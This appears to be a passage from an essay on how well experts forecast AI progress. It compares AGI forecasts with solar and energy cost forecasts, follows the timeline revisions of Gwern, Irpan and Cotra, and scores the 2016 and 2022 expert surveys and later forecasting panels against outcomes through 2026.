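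Way and colleagues write that the inflation-adjusted costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant, so nuclear power is less unusual than it may seem. Companies have captured carbon dioxide for about fifty years to help extract oil, and capturing it has not become any cheaper. Mining and drilling methods have improved enormously, but the easy deposits run out, so fuel costs about the same as it did more than a century ago.

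Some trends stopped after a period of rapid progress. Concorde carried passengers faster than sound from 1976 to 2003, and no airline has offered supersonic flights since. Processor clock speeds, the number of steps a chip performs each second, rose quickly until the mid-2000s and then levelled off, although chips kept improving in other ways. Nuclear fusion still supplies no electricity to the public. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting* discusses an old forecast, which proved correct, that fusion would not be a significant source of energy in 2000. These cases are reasons to doubt that experts always underestimate the speed of progress, but a few famous technologies cannot show how often experts err in each direction.

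### Selection and missing records

People study the forecasts of solar power because solar power succeeded, and this selection can make sound forecasters look biased. Suppose that, of 100 young technologies, ten will become 15% cheaper every year and the other ninety will not become cheaper at all. A forecaster who cannot tell them apart expects an average price fall of 1.5% a year and forecasts that for each one. Historians who write about the ten that succeeded will find that she underestimated their annual price falls by a factor of ten. She slightly overestimated the other ninety, but few people check those forecasts.

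Judging forecasters only on technologies that turned out to improve quickly is unfair if they couldn't have known which ones would. This is a better defence of people who doubted solar power in 1960, or neural networks in 1990, than of those who made solar forecasts in the 2010s. Panels had been getting about 10% cheaper a year since 1980, so forecasters in the 2010s could already see that solar was improving quickly.

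Farmer and Lafond's test has a similar problem. They began with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear power, that showed no significant improvement. They chose which to drop using all the data, including years that many of the forecasts were meant to predict, so a forecaster at the time could not have made the same selection. Their result therefore measures how well trends hold for technologies that keep improving, and an AI researcher in 2016 could not be sure that deep learning was one of them.

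A fair test would use every forecast experts made, including those about technologies now forgotten. Open Philanthropy's researcher looked for records of such forecasts and concluded that we can learn little from them. Many are too vague to judge. For example, a 1964 forecast was for "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and it is unclear whether a chess computer would count. Forecasters also rarely stated how confident they were, and there was usually no simple alternative forecast to compare theirs with.

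Even clear forecasts can be hard to score. Open Philanthropy commissioned a study of more than 400 long-range forecasts, and the scorers treated each one as a prediction of when something would first happen. A 1975 forecast described the antennas that would serve deep-space missions in 1985, and the scorers marked it as 13 years off because those antennas already existed in 1972. Open Philanthropy advised against drawing major conclusions from the results.

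The best records come from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who asked people for probabilities of political and economic events. The scores Open Philanthropy quotes imply that on the longer-range questions, mostly three to five years ahead, experts' probabilities were off by about 16 percentage points on average. People forecasting outside their own field were off by about 14. Politics is very different from AI, but these results are a reason not to assume that the AI experts in Walsh's survey forecast HLMI better than his readers did just because they knew more about the obstacles.

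### Applying this to AGI

No AI winter had influenced the energy forecasts, so they make general conservatism a more likely explanation for the long AGI timelines. By 2017, an AGI forecaster could have read Hoekstra's comparison and Farmer and Lafond's test, and taken them as a reason to give somewhat more weight to early dates.

But forecasting solar costs was a much easier task. Cost per watt is a measured quantity with a curve going back decades, and the goal can be a definite price. If the cost falls at a steady rate r on the logarithmic scale, the wait is

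years to the goal = ln(current cost ÷ target cost) ÷ r

In 2013, solar panels cost $0.82 per watt and the price was falling by about 10% a year (r = 0.10), so a forecaster could calculate that it would reach $0.20 in about 14 years. Being unsure of the target price by a factor of two would change her date by only seven years.

For AGI, nobody had agreed on what to measure or knew how far away the goal was. Training compute was the closest equivalent to a cost curve, but Carey's estimates of how much computation AGI might need varied too widely to give a date. Even an AI researcher who accepted the whole record of solar power would not have known what numbers to use in a similar forecast for AGI.

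*Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* reports that experts do poorly when asked directly for the future costs of energy technologies, especially new ones. Asking them to rate things they know works better, such as how complex a design is and how much it must be adapted to customers' needs. Analysts then use the record of older technologies to convert these ratings into rates of cost decline. In a test on solar and wind power, the resulting ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%.

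Surveys of AI researchers mostly asked directly for the date of a distant goal, a method that works badly. They also asked about narrower milestones, which respondents knew more about, but nobody had a tested rule for turning those answers into a date for AGI. The choice of rule matters a great deal. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of equipment for making hydrogen, found that defensible models gave very different forecasts even when they assumed the same rate of learning.

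The size of the error in energy forecasts can't be carried over to AI either. On a logarithmic scale, solar costs fell about six times as fast as the average projection. If the machine-learning researchers of 2016 had underestimated progress by the same factor, HLMI would have taken about seven years instead of the 45 they forecast, and machines would have been doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2023. That did not happen, so the researchers' error, if they made one, was smaller than the solar modellers'.

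An AI researcher would have come closest to making the IEA's mistake by believing that computing power was the main obstacle, knowing how fast training compute was growing, and still expecting progress to slow immediately.

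## 2020 to 2022: forecasters revise and say why

Between 2020 and 2022, several people who had held long timelines published shorter ones and explained why. Some cited new results, which would make their old forecasts reasonable for the time. Others said they had overlooked something already published or had reasoned badly, which is closer to what critics of the long forecasts mean by bias.

### GPT-3 and the charge against the experts

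OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. It had much the same design as GPT-2 but 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many. Most surprisingly, it could pick up a task from a few examples in its input. Given some English phrases with their French translations, followed by another English phrase, GPT-3 would often translate the last one, although its weights did not change and nobody had trained it specifically to translate. It could also do some arithmetic, unscramble anagrams and complete analogies from college entrance tests.

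Gwern, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, took this as strong support for the view that simple networks become generally intelligent when they are large enough and learn from enough varied data. He also explained why larger networks might stop relying on the shortcuts that McCoy and others had found in smaller ones. A network can memorize thousands of sums but not every sum on the internet, so with enough examples, the easiest way to predict the answers is to learn arithmetic.

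GPT-3 was the first good test of the sceptics' premise that much larger networks would still fail in the same ways. It cost only about $5 million to train, by Gwern's estimate, and its loss fell roughly as Kaplan's scaling law implied.

Gwern accused AI researchers of having no coherent model of progress and of learning nothing from their failed predictions. He thought they mainly wanted to defend the status quo, calm the public and stay respectable, so they would say the same things whether or not scaling led to AGI. If so, their public statements were not evidence either way. He recalled that from 2014 to 2016 eminent people routinely warned that hype might trigger an "AI winter".

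Gwern's best evidence was what other laboratories did. Five months after GPT-3, none of them had announced an ordinary network with more than 17 billion parameters, a tenth of GPT-3's size. But five months is a short time to plan and fund such a project. He also wrongly thought GPT-3 was unlikely to start an arms race.

His account of his own views makes the charge less convincing. He dismissed the scaling hypothesis in 2004 because it smacked of numerology, and GPT-3 still surprised him in 2020 because he had thought the gains from scale were starting to slow in other large models. He knew of nobody who had predicted GPT-3's abilities quantitatively. Yet he also called the decade's progress easy to predict for anyone who had listened to the right people, such as Moravec, who in 1998 expected affordable computers to rival a person in the 2020s. Moravec's forecast of computing power held up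 well, but a reader in 2015 could not have used it to tell which abilities would appear at which model size.

Gwern tried the extrapolation that he accused the experts of avoiding. He guessed that a person's loss at predicting text would be half of GPT-3's, or about 0.86. Reaching that loss would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute under the scaling law. Developers would get there in 2027 if training compute kept doubling every 3.4 months, or in 2038 if they waited until the training run cost about $1 billion. He called the exercise irresponsible, and the result is very sensitive to his guess about human loss. If that loss is 1.0 instead of 0.86, the same law requires about 23 times less compute, which brings the 2038 date forward by six years.

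Others drew the opposite conclusion from GPT-3. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern recalled that the consensus in May 2020 was that GPT-3 was disappointing, because such a large model had made only moderate gains on standard tests. *larger language models may disappoint you*, an essay replying directly to the enthusiasts, predicted that bigger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not. It predicted that they would get better at abstract reasoning but remain weak at it.

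### Irpan's two revisions

Alex Irpan, who had catalogued the failures of reinforcement learning in 2018, is a useful case because he wrote down his probabilities. Irpan (2020), in *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up*, defined AGI as a system that matches or exceeds people at 95% or more of economically valuable work. Irpan (2024) revised the forecast again:

| Chance of AGI | Forecast in 2015 | Forecast in 2020 | Forecast in 2024 |
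|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2045 | 2035 | 2028 |
| 25% | Not given | Not given | 2035 |
| 50% | 2050 | 2045 | 2045 |
| 90% | 2070 | 2070 | 2070 |

His median forecast moved only five years between 2015 and 2024, but his probabilities for specific dates changed much more. In 2015 he gave AGI by 2045 a 10% chance, and in 2020 he gave it 50%, a ninefold increase in the odds. His probability of AGI by 2035 rose from 10% in 2020 to 25% in 2024, which tripled the odds.

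Only part of the ninefold rise was a response to evidence. In 2015 Irpan had put 40% of the probability into the five years before 2050, a distribution he later called absurdly skewed. He had since been surprised too often to keep such a narrow range. He also said he chose the years in his new forecast by gut feeling.

Some of his reasons did rest on new results. In 2015 the most successful networks learned from hand-labelled examples, and he expected the supply of labels to limit progress. The measurements by Hestness and colleagues supported this expectation, since they implied that an image classifier ten times larger should have about 56 times as much data. Then methods that needed no labels improved faster than he expected, and GPT-3 learned from unlabelled web text. He had already shortened his timeline before people began experimenting with GPT-3, but GPT-3 prompted him to write about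 the change.

Irpan also shortened his forecast because of an argument that had been available for years. He hadn't read Yudkowsky's 2017 essay when it came out, because a friend's summary made him think he already knew what was in it. When he finally read it, he decided that he too had failed to allow for better tools, and that correcting this "deserved shaving off a few years". He blames his neglect of a good argument on overconfidence, not on fear of repeating old failures.

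He also raised his guess for how much of the progress towards AGI would come from computing power rather than new ideas, from 50% in 2015 to 65% in 2020 and 80% in 2024.

In 2020 he tried to imagine how AGI could arrive soon. In his scenario, somebody would build a useful product on a large language model, the revenue would pay for larger models, and researchers would concentrate on the few methods that scaled. He thought it unlikely that all of this would happen, but by 2024 he believed it had. He had also expected it to be very hard to make a next-word predictor follow a user's intentions. Further training on examples of instructions turned out to be enough, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way did better than a 175-billion-parameter model without that training.

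He still left his median at 2045. He thought AGI would come fairly soon if scaling kept working and would take a long time if it stopped, so new evidence for scaling mostly raised the probability he gave to early dates.

### How biological anchors worked

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made the most detailed forecast of the period in a 2020 draft report, which she discussed in AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), a podcast interview. She forecast transformative AI, which she pictured as a model able to do almost everything that remote workers do, especially scientific research. Her method had four parts:

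1. **Compute needed.** She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a model with the methods of 2020. For the main estimates she assumed a model about as powerful as the human brain and used scaling laws to work out how many training examples it would need. She then allowed for how long each example would last, from seconds to years, because a model may have to work on a long task before anyone can tell whether it succeeded. A much higher estimate used all the computation that animal brains had done during evolution. These were the "biological anchors", and she took a weighted average of them.
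2. **Algorithmic progress.** Better methods reduce the computation needed for a given result.
3. **Price.** Each dollar buys more computation every year.
4. **Spending.** Developers become willing to pay for larger training runs.

The chance of transformative AI by a given year was then the probability that the compute needed was no more than developers could afford by that year. The result was a median of about 2050, but other plausible inputs gave very different dates, which *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* collects:

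| Cotra's assumptions | Chance by 2036 | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 2% | 2090 |
| Best guess | 18% | 2050 |
| Aggressive | 45% | 2040 |

Critics attacked the anchors most, but the rate of growth turned out to matter more. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the report implied that effective compute, meaning computation adjusted for better methods, would grow about 3.6-fold a year. Later data suggest that it grew 10.7-fold. For a gap of twelve orders of magnitude, the wait at a constant rate is

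years = 12 ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth)

This gives about 22 years at the lower rate and 12 at the higher. By comparison, making the anchor ten times larger adds less than two years at the lower rate.

Most of the error came from Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress, which was about 30% a year. Later estimates put it at about 200%. She wrote that she had done very little research on it. Her main source had found that the computation needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months, which is equivalent to progress of about 68% a year. She assumed a slower rate because researchers had been working directly on image recognition but could not work directly on a transformative model. She also said that some readers might reasonably adjust the figure upward instead.

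She assumed slower progress than the record showed, which looks like the energy modellers' conservatism, but using the measured rate unchanged would have removed less than a third of her error on a logarithmic scale. The rest came from the data, because AlexNet's task had become easy by 2019 and methods improved faster on harder tasks.

### Why Cotra moved her date

In 2020 Cotra gave transformative AI about a 15% chance of arriving by 2036, and her median arrival date was about 2050. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra 2022), posted before the release of ChatGPT, raised the chance to 35% and moved the median to about 2040.

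She listed her reasons roughly in order of importance, starting with a change in the target. She now thought AI would transform the world once it could automate most AI research, because AI systems doing that research would soon produce systems able to do the rest. If they sped the field up tenfold, ten years of remaining work would take one. No experiment between 2020 and 2022 had established this, and people had been discussing machines that design better machines since the 1960s. The new target is also easier to reach, which accounts for some of the ten years between her two medians and makes them hard to compare.

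Cotra's second reason also rested mostly on argument rather than new evidence. She had assumed that a transformative model must learn new skills as efficiently as people do, which might require training on very long tasks. She wrote that she had seen little evidence that such training would take less compute than she had thought. Instead, she had decided that a model could speed up AI research without learning that efficiently, since programming gives quick feedback. Her third change was to explicitly model larger successors of GPT-3, a possibility she had thought of in 2020 but found less salient.

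Faster progress on some benchmarks than forecasters had predicted did play a part. Other developments made her more cautious. She was surprised that companies had not found more profitable uses for language models. Research in 2022 also showed that developers should train models on more data than Kaplan's work had suggested. This lengthened her model's forecast because the model set the size of the network by comparison with the brain. A commenter objected that a way to reach the same performance with less compute should shorten a timeline, which is correct for someone who cares about performance rather than size.

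Informed people still disagreed after hundreds of hours of work on the question. *AI Timelines*, a later discussion between Cotra and two other forecasters, gives their median estimates of the time until AI could automate 99% of fully remote jobs. Daniel Kokotajlo of OpenAI said 4 years, Cotra said 13 and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI said 40.

### A test with professional forecasters

The benchmark results that impressed Cotra came from a forecasting contest. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores AI would reach on four tests by June of each year from 2022 to 2025, as he describes in *AI forecasting two years in*. The two most notable tests were MATH, competition mathematics problems that need a written answer, and MMLU, multiple-choice questions on specialised subjects up to postgraduate level.

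The best score on MATH was then about 7%. The forecasters' median forecast for June 2022 was about 13%, and they did not expect 50% until 2025. The actual score in June 2022 was 50.3%. On MMLU, they expected about 57%, and the actual score was about 67%.

Both results fell at the far upper end of the forecasts. One participant commented on *AI forecasting one year in* that the contest's software limited how wide a range people could enter. With a wider range, the MMLU score might have fallen inside the participant's 90% interval, but the MATH score would very likely still have been above the 95th percentile.

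These professional forecasters had no careers in AI to protect and no reason to remember its winters, so their error is better evidence that forecasters are generally conservative than that memories of the winters biased them. Steinhardt adds that he and the AI experts he talked to had also underestimated progress.

The forecasters may still have handled the evidence reasonably. They had MATH results from only two models, and the technique of having a model write out its reasoning step by step came later. The two surprises were also related, because large language models produced both. Progress was slower than the forecasters expected on a third test, which measured how well image classifiers resist deliberate attempts to fool them.

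### Hinton and Bengio

Two pioneers of deep learning revised their forecasts in 2023. Geoffrey Hinton, whose group built AlexNet, said on leaving Google in May that he no longer thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. One of his reasons was that many copies of a digital network can share what each of them learns, which brains can't do. Citing recent advances, Yoshua Bengio told a US Senate subcommittee in July that human-level AI, which had seemed decades or even centuries away, might now come within a few years or decades.

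Hinton is the sort of person the winter hypothesis describes. He began his doctorate at Edinburgh shortly before the Lighthill report and worked on neural networks through decades when most of the field ignored them. But he believed in the method throughout, and he gave a technical reason for changing his forecast. He had also noticed the trend by 2020, when he joked, in a remark Gwern quotes, that extrapolating GPT-3's performance suggested the answer to life, the universe and everything was 4.398 trillion parameters. He did not say publicly that he had changed his mind until three years later.

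### Why trying the models changed people's minds

Many people shortened their timelines only after they had used ChatGPT or GPT-4. Some had known about the scaling laws for years and fully expected better models. Seeing an expected result should not change a forecast much.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster in 2020 thinks there is an 80% chance of an impressive language model within three years. If it appears, she will give AGI within twenty years a 40% chance, and if it doesn't, 5%. Her estimate today should be the average of the two, weighted by how likely each is:

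0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 5% = 33%

She can still expect to move upwards, since there is an 80% chance that she will go from 33% to 40%, but the likely small rise has to balance the unlikely large fall. If she says 15% today, her beliefs are inconsistent, because people should never think there is more than a 1 in *k* chance that their probability will later grow *k*-fold. At 15%, she can give at most a 37.5% chance to ever reaching 40%, but she gives it 80%.

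People may break this rule because a future system seems abstract until they can talk to it. They accept the argument from the trend but still expect the world to go on as before, which is a form of status quo bias.

People may also have overreacted when they used the model, because fluent conversation may impress them more than it should. In that case, the calmer estimate they made in advance was better. But someone who had thought such a model unlikely before 2030 was right to revise a great deal. We could tell these cases apart only if people had written down beforehand what they expected and how they would respond to it, but hardly anyone did.

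### How far to believe the explanations

Some converts blamed themselves for missing old arguments. New Savanna, a blog, quotes a vision researcher whose carefully designed system lost in early 2021 to a simple one with far more computing power behind it. He then found that Moravec had made the case for raw computing power in an essay of 1976. The main reasons people gave can be sorted like this:

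| Forecaster | New evidence | Already available | Fault admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irpan, 2020 | Learning without labels, GPT-3 | Tools keep improving | Too narrow a range |
| Irpan, 2024 | ChatGPT's success, training on instructions | None | Expected to need more new ideas |
| Gwern, 2020 | GPT-3 stayed on the scaling curve | Moravec's forecasts | Had dismissed scaling |
| Cotra, 2022 | Benchmark results | Automating AI research may be enough | Gave larger GPT models too little attention |
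| Vision researcher, 2021 | Defeat by a simpler system | Moravec's 1976 essay | None |
| Hinton and Bengio, 2023 | Recent language models | None | None |

The middle column is the most relevant to bias and also the most distorted by hindsight. By 2021 Moravec's 1976 essay seemed correct and neglected, but for most of the intervening years it had seemed like one of many unproven ideas. Irpan's case is stronger because his point about tools was sound whether or not GPT-3 succeeded.

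The people who write such accounts are also not typical. Forecasters who kept their old timelines had little reason to publish essays about it, and respondents to the 2022 repeat of the expert survey still put HLMI at around 2060. Not every revision lasted, either. In *How my views on AI changed every year 2017-2024*, Guzey went from expecting AGI in decades to expecting it within a few years, and then to doubting that the concept was coherent.

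None of the forecasters in the table gave the memory of AI winters as a reason for their earlier long timelines. Only Gwern mentioned a winter in his explanation, and he was describing what other experts had warned about. This is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because people are poor judges of why they believed something and the group includes few veterans. Irpan, for instance, started in machine learning around 2015.

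Irpan may still have picked up the field's habit of playing down hype. In 2024 he said that AI is one of the few subjects whose own researchers try to do this, but he did not say where the habit came from. He also stressed that he was not predicting early AGI to fit in.

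## 2023 to 2026: the old forecasts scored against events

Milestone forecasts allow a stricter check than revisions that forecasters publish themselves, since those forecasters choose which mistakes to admit. The 2016 survey collected dates for 32 milestones, and most of those dates have now passed. Levermore (2023) scored the forecasts in February 2023 and estimated that the experts had expected about nine of the milestones to be feasible by then. He judged that ten were, which counts against the charge of bias.

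### The 2016 forecasts after six years

A milestone counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could reach it within a year, whether or not it chose to try. Levermore therefore allowed an extra year and checked what the experts had predicted for 5.5 years after the survey. He used their median years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of each milestone to estimate its chance by 5.5 years, then added up the chances to get an expected total. For example, fourteen milestones at about 15% each contribute 2.1 to the total, and five at about 55% contribute 2.75. He was less sure how many milestones had been met, and gave a 90% interval of 7 to 15.

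He also calculated a Brier score, a standard measure of the accuracy of probabilities:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the probability that the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 70% costs 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Levermore compared the experts' score with what they would have scored if they had put every milestone later or sooner:

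| Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Every wait 1.5 times as long | 0.27 |
| Every wait 1.2 times as long | 0.25 |
| As the experts gave them | 0.21 |
| Every wait shortened by a factor of 1.2 | 0.24 |
| Every wait shortened by a factor of 1.5 | 0.29 |

If memories of AI winters had made the experts' forecasts too long, shortening those forecasts should have improved the score, but it made the score worse. The experts of 2016 therefore look about as well calibrated on near-term tasks as the rival view predicts.

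A score of 0.21 is not impressive in itself, though, because giving all 32 milestones the same 28% chance, or nine in 32, would have scored 0.216. The experts did know something about which tasks would come first, since their score worsened to 0.31 when Levermore shuffled their forecasts at random among the milestones. But some of their confident forecasts failed, which cancelled most of the benefit. They got the overall pace right, but AI moved faster than they expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics.

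Levermore could also score only the half of the respondents who had named years for fixed probabilities, because the other half were asked about periods of ten years or more. As with HLMI, the half he scored was often the more optimistic one. It gave AI a 50% chance of composing a top-forty song within ten years, while the other half put the chance at 27.5%. In a sample of ten milestones, Levermore found that the other half gave later forecasts for five, the same for three and earlier ones for two.

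A prediction tournament had a similar result. Open Philanthropy commissioned it in 2019 from Metaculus, a website that scores its users' forecasts. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had clear answers, and Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, checked where each answer fell in the forecasters' predicted range. He found no overall bias in either direction, but the forecasters had underestimated scores on AI benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers.

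The errors on the benchmark questions matter most for AGI, because those questions measured what AI could do, and the forecasters expected slower progress than occurred. Some of the computing questions were about supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the count of papers over six months may depend on conference deadlines. The forecasters' predictions also beat chance only narrowly and did worse than Metaculus forecasts on other subjects.

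### The 2022 panel

Katja Grace's team asked the same questions again in the summer of 2022, and 738 researchers answered. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports their answers, along with those from a larger survey in October 2023. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the essayist Scott Alexander compared the 2016 and 2022 panels milestone by milestone. He was amazed by the accuracy of the 2016 panel and appalled by the 2022 panel.

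By his count, nine milestones had been reached by early 2023, all of them earlier than the 2022 panel had predicted. The panel had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of being reached that early.

Three of the nine had already happened when the panel answered. In 2019 a program called Pluribus beat professional poker players, including a World Series of Poker champion, but the panel didn't expect a machine good enough to win the World Series until 2027. By 2021 programs could sort unfamiliar objects into classes and write simple Python code, both of which the panel expected in 2025.

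The panel also overestimated the wait for milestones that had not been reached when it was surveyed in July 2022. ChatGPT came out a few months after the survey closed, and Alexander's judges ruled that it reached five more milestones. The panel had expected these to take four, five, five, nine and ten years. Respondents may have assumed that questions about milestones already reached meant something harder, but they had no such reason to misread these five.

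The panel also predicted the order of the milestones poorly. The correlation between the predicted and actual orders was only 0.1 to 0.2. The panel expected AI to beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds before it reached any other milestone, but AI had still not done so when Alexander wrote.

Ignorance probably explains part of this. Respondents forecast dates for tasks from all areas of AI, and a specialist in computer vision may never have heard of the poker program Pluribus. But such a respondent could still have allowed for the possibility that poker programs were further along than she thought, and the panel's narrow ranges suggest that few did.

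### Distances that sound reasonable

The same community, answering the same questions, did well in 2016 and badly in 2022. Alexander suggests that the respondents were expressing how hard each task sounded rather than really forecasting when it would be done. On this account, they chose about three years for easy tasks, five to ten for middling ones and fifty for hard ones. In 2016 these estimates happened to fit what came next. The respondents gave much the same estimates in 2022, but by then many of the middling tasks were months away or already done.

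He connects this with Platt's law, named after the writer Charles Platt, who observed that forecasts of human-level AI always put it about thirty years away. That is near enough to interest the audience but too far off for anyone to ask which current project will succeed, and the forecaster will probably have retired by then.

The two surveys allow a rough test of whether respondents had in mind fixed dates or a fixed number of years away. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast dates should have stayed the same if respondents were thinking in dates, and moved six years later if they were thinking in years away. The forecast date for the median milestone moved three years later, halfway between the two.

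That result alone doesn't show that anyone reasoned badly. Someone who gives a task a constant yearly chance should keep predicting that it is the same number of years away, like the die-roller who always expects twenty more rolls. The respondents had also seen new evidence, which should have moved some of their dates earlier. But a constant yearly chance can't justify predicting that a task is five years away after somebody has solved it. The milestones that AI had already reached therefore support Alexander's reading better than the three-year shift does.

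Three forecast dates moved much closer: publishable mathematical theorems by 29 years, matching the best competitors in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, by 24 years, and a bestselling novel by 14 years. Respondents were willing to revise a forecast of "fifty years" once they had seen language models improve.

### The 2016 table in late 2026

The 2016 panel gave 28 of the 32 milestones at least a 50% chance of being reached by the middle of 2026. Levermore's reading of the panel's probabilities, applied at ten years instead of 5.5, gives an expected total of about 18 milestones reached. The table lists the milestones that AI has reached or probably reached, the most distant ones, and the best-known ones that are behind forecast. The dates for the two panels come from Alexander.

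| Milestone | 2016 panel | 2022 panel | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | Reached in 2019 |
| Group unfamiliar objects into classes | 2020–21 | 2025 | Reached in 2021 |
| Write simple Python programs | 2026 | 2025 | Reached in 2021 |
| Turn a video into one from a new angle | 2026 | 2027 | Reached in 2021, but disputed |
| Transcribe speech as well as a person | 2026 | 2027 | Reached in 2022, but disputed |
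| Learn to sort very long lists | 2021 | 2027 | Reached in 2022 |
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert | 2021 | 2026–27 | Reached in 2022 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | 2027 | Reached in 2022 |
| Give good answers where no answer is definitely correct | 2026 | 2032 | Reached in 2022 |
| Explain its own moves in a game | 2026 | 2031 | Reached in 2022 |
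| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | Reached by 2023, but disputed |
| Match the best competitors in the Putnam | 2051 | 2027 | Very probably reached by 2026 |
| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | Probably reached in 2026 |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 2046 | 2032 | Not reached by 2023 |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2024 | Not reached by 2023, so late |
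| Fold laundry as well as the best people | 2021–22 | 2027 | Not reached by 2023, so late |
| Assemble any Lego set | 2026 | 2027 | Not reached by 2023 |
| Beat the fastest people over 5 km with a two-legged robot | 2026 | 2032 | Not reached by 2023 |

The mathematics forecasts are the most revealing because they are the only distant forecasts on the list that events have tested. Todd reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven with a million-dollar reward, in September 2026. By October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. If even a few of those proofs are sound, AI can prove theorems fit for top journals about 40 years before the panel's median date.

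Nobody has formally validated the Millennium result yet, and Todd expects validation could take several years. Levermore's version of the milestone also requires AI to generate the theorems it proves, which is more than solving problems mathematicians have already posed. A strict judge could therefore still count the milestone as unmet. The Putnam milestone is a safer case because its problems have known answers and are meant for students. A system that can settle research questions should match the best competitors, which would put this milestone about 25 years ahead of the forecast.

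These misses look less serious beside the panel's full forecast. The panel gave theorems a 10% chance within ten years, so success in 2026 is a one-in-ten surprise. It gave the Putnam a 10% chance within 15 years, so the earlier success there is somewhat more surprising. The two also count as little more than one surprise, since a system that can do research mathematics can probably do contest mathematics too. A few surprises of this size are to be expected among many distant forecasts, but the panel made only four with medians of 20 years or more, and two of them have probably come true already.

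The 2016 panel was too optimistic about other tasks, including some physical ones. Laundry and Angry Birds were already overdue in 2023, so later progress in robotics can't make those forecasts right. The panel also expected StarCraft, telephone banking and learning Atari games in 20 minutes too early. Its forecasts for Lego and the 5 km race are harder to score. The median for both was 2026, so they count as misses only if no laboratory could manage the tasks by now, and we can't infer that from AI's success at mathematics.

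Much of the scoring depends on judgment. Levermore and Alexander disagreed about whether AI in early 2023 could write a good history essay. Alexander also scored the video and transcription milestones inconsistently, marking them as reached for the 2016 panel but as unreached for the 2022 panel. Other milestones require a song "indistinguishable" from one by Taylor Swift, or translation as good as a fluent amateur's, and two reasonable judges could easily differ on both.

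AI has reached 13 of the 32 milestones, including the two in mathematics. The panel expected 18. A lenient judge could count about five more in speech, music and translation alone, and a strict one might count none of those, so the total is unlikely to show a large error in either direction. The panel's forecasts were clearly too early for physical tasks and games, and much too late for advanced mathematics.

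### Forecasts made since 2024

Later forecasters had the benefit of ChatGPT and its successors, and their results depend a great deal on who they were. At the end of 2024 a survey organized by AI Digest asked people to predict the following year's AI results. Its 421 respondents were mostly junior, and half expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the outcomes:

| Measure, end of 2025 | At the time of the forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
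|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
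| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The double figures appear because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. The respondents were about right on the benchmarks, guessing too high on one and too low on two. They badly underestimated revenue, partly because the survey's starting figure was already out of date, and they overestimated how much the public would worry.

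Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 did no better than those who expected it later. This needn't be surprising, Epoch AI explains, because two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about HLMI if only one of them thinks the benchmarks measure most of what matters. Accuracy on short-term forecasts is therefore limited evidence about HLMI forecasts, and Levermore warned that his scores have the same limit.

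Established forecasters did worse. In August 2025 Todd joined LEAP, a Forecasting Research Institute panel of experts, top-ranked forecasters and members of the public. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel predicted. The actual score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. For LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, also well above the panel's average, but AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025.

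The research organisation METR measures the length of the tasks AI systems can complete at a given success rate, counting length as the time a skilled person needs. Most of the panel expected the length at an 80% success rate to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it reached that in April. Tetlock's "superforecasters", people with the best records on political and economic questions, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined yearly revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and it was $100 billion by July.

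Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, while AI experts did better but still underestimated it. He finds that the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, since things they expected within six months took six to eighteen. Todd has a stake in the result because he had argued in 2025 that AGI might come by 2030, but he says his own forecasts also underestimated progress.

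His explanation doesn't involve old failures. Progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last. He often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also misread benchmark scores. When a score is near zero, a rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, and the next step of the same size is to 8%, not 6%. The subjects who extended number series by adding the last step again made the same error.

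Todd and most of the panel correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

### Forecasts that were too fast

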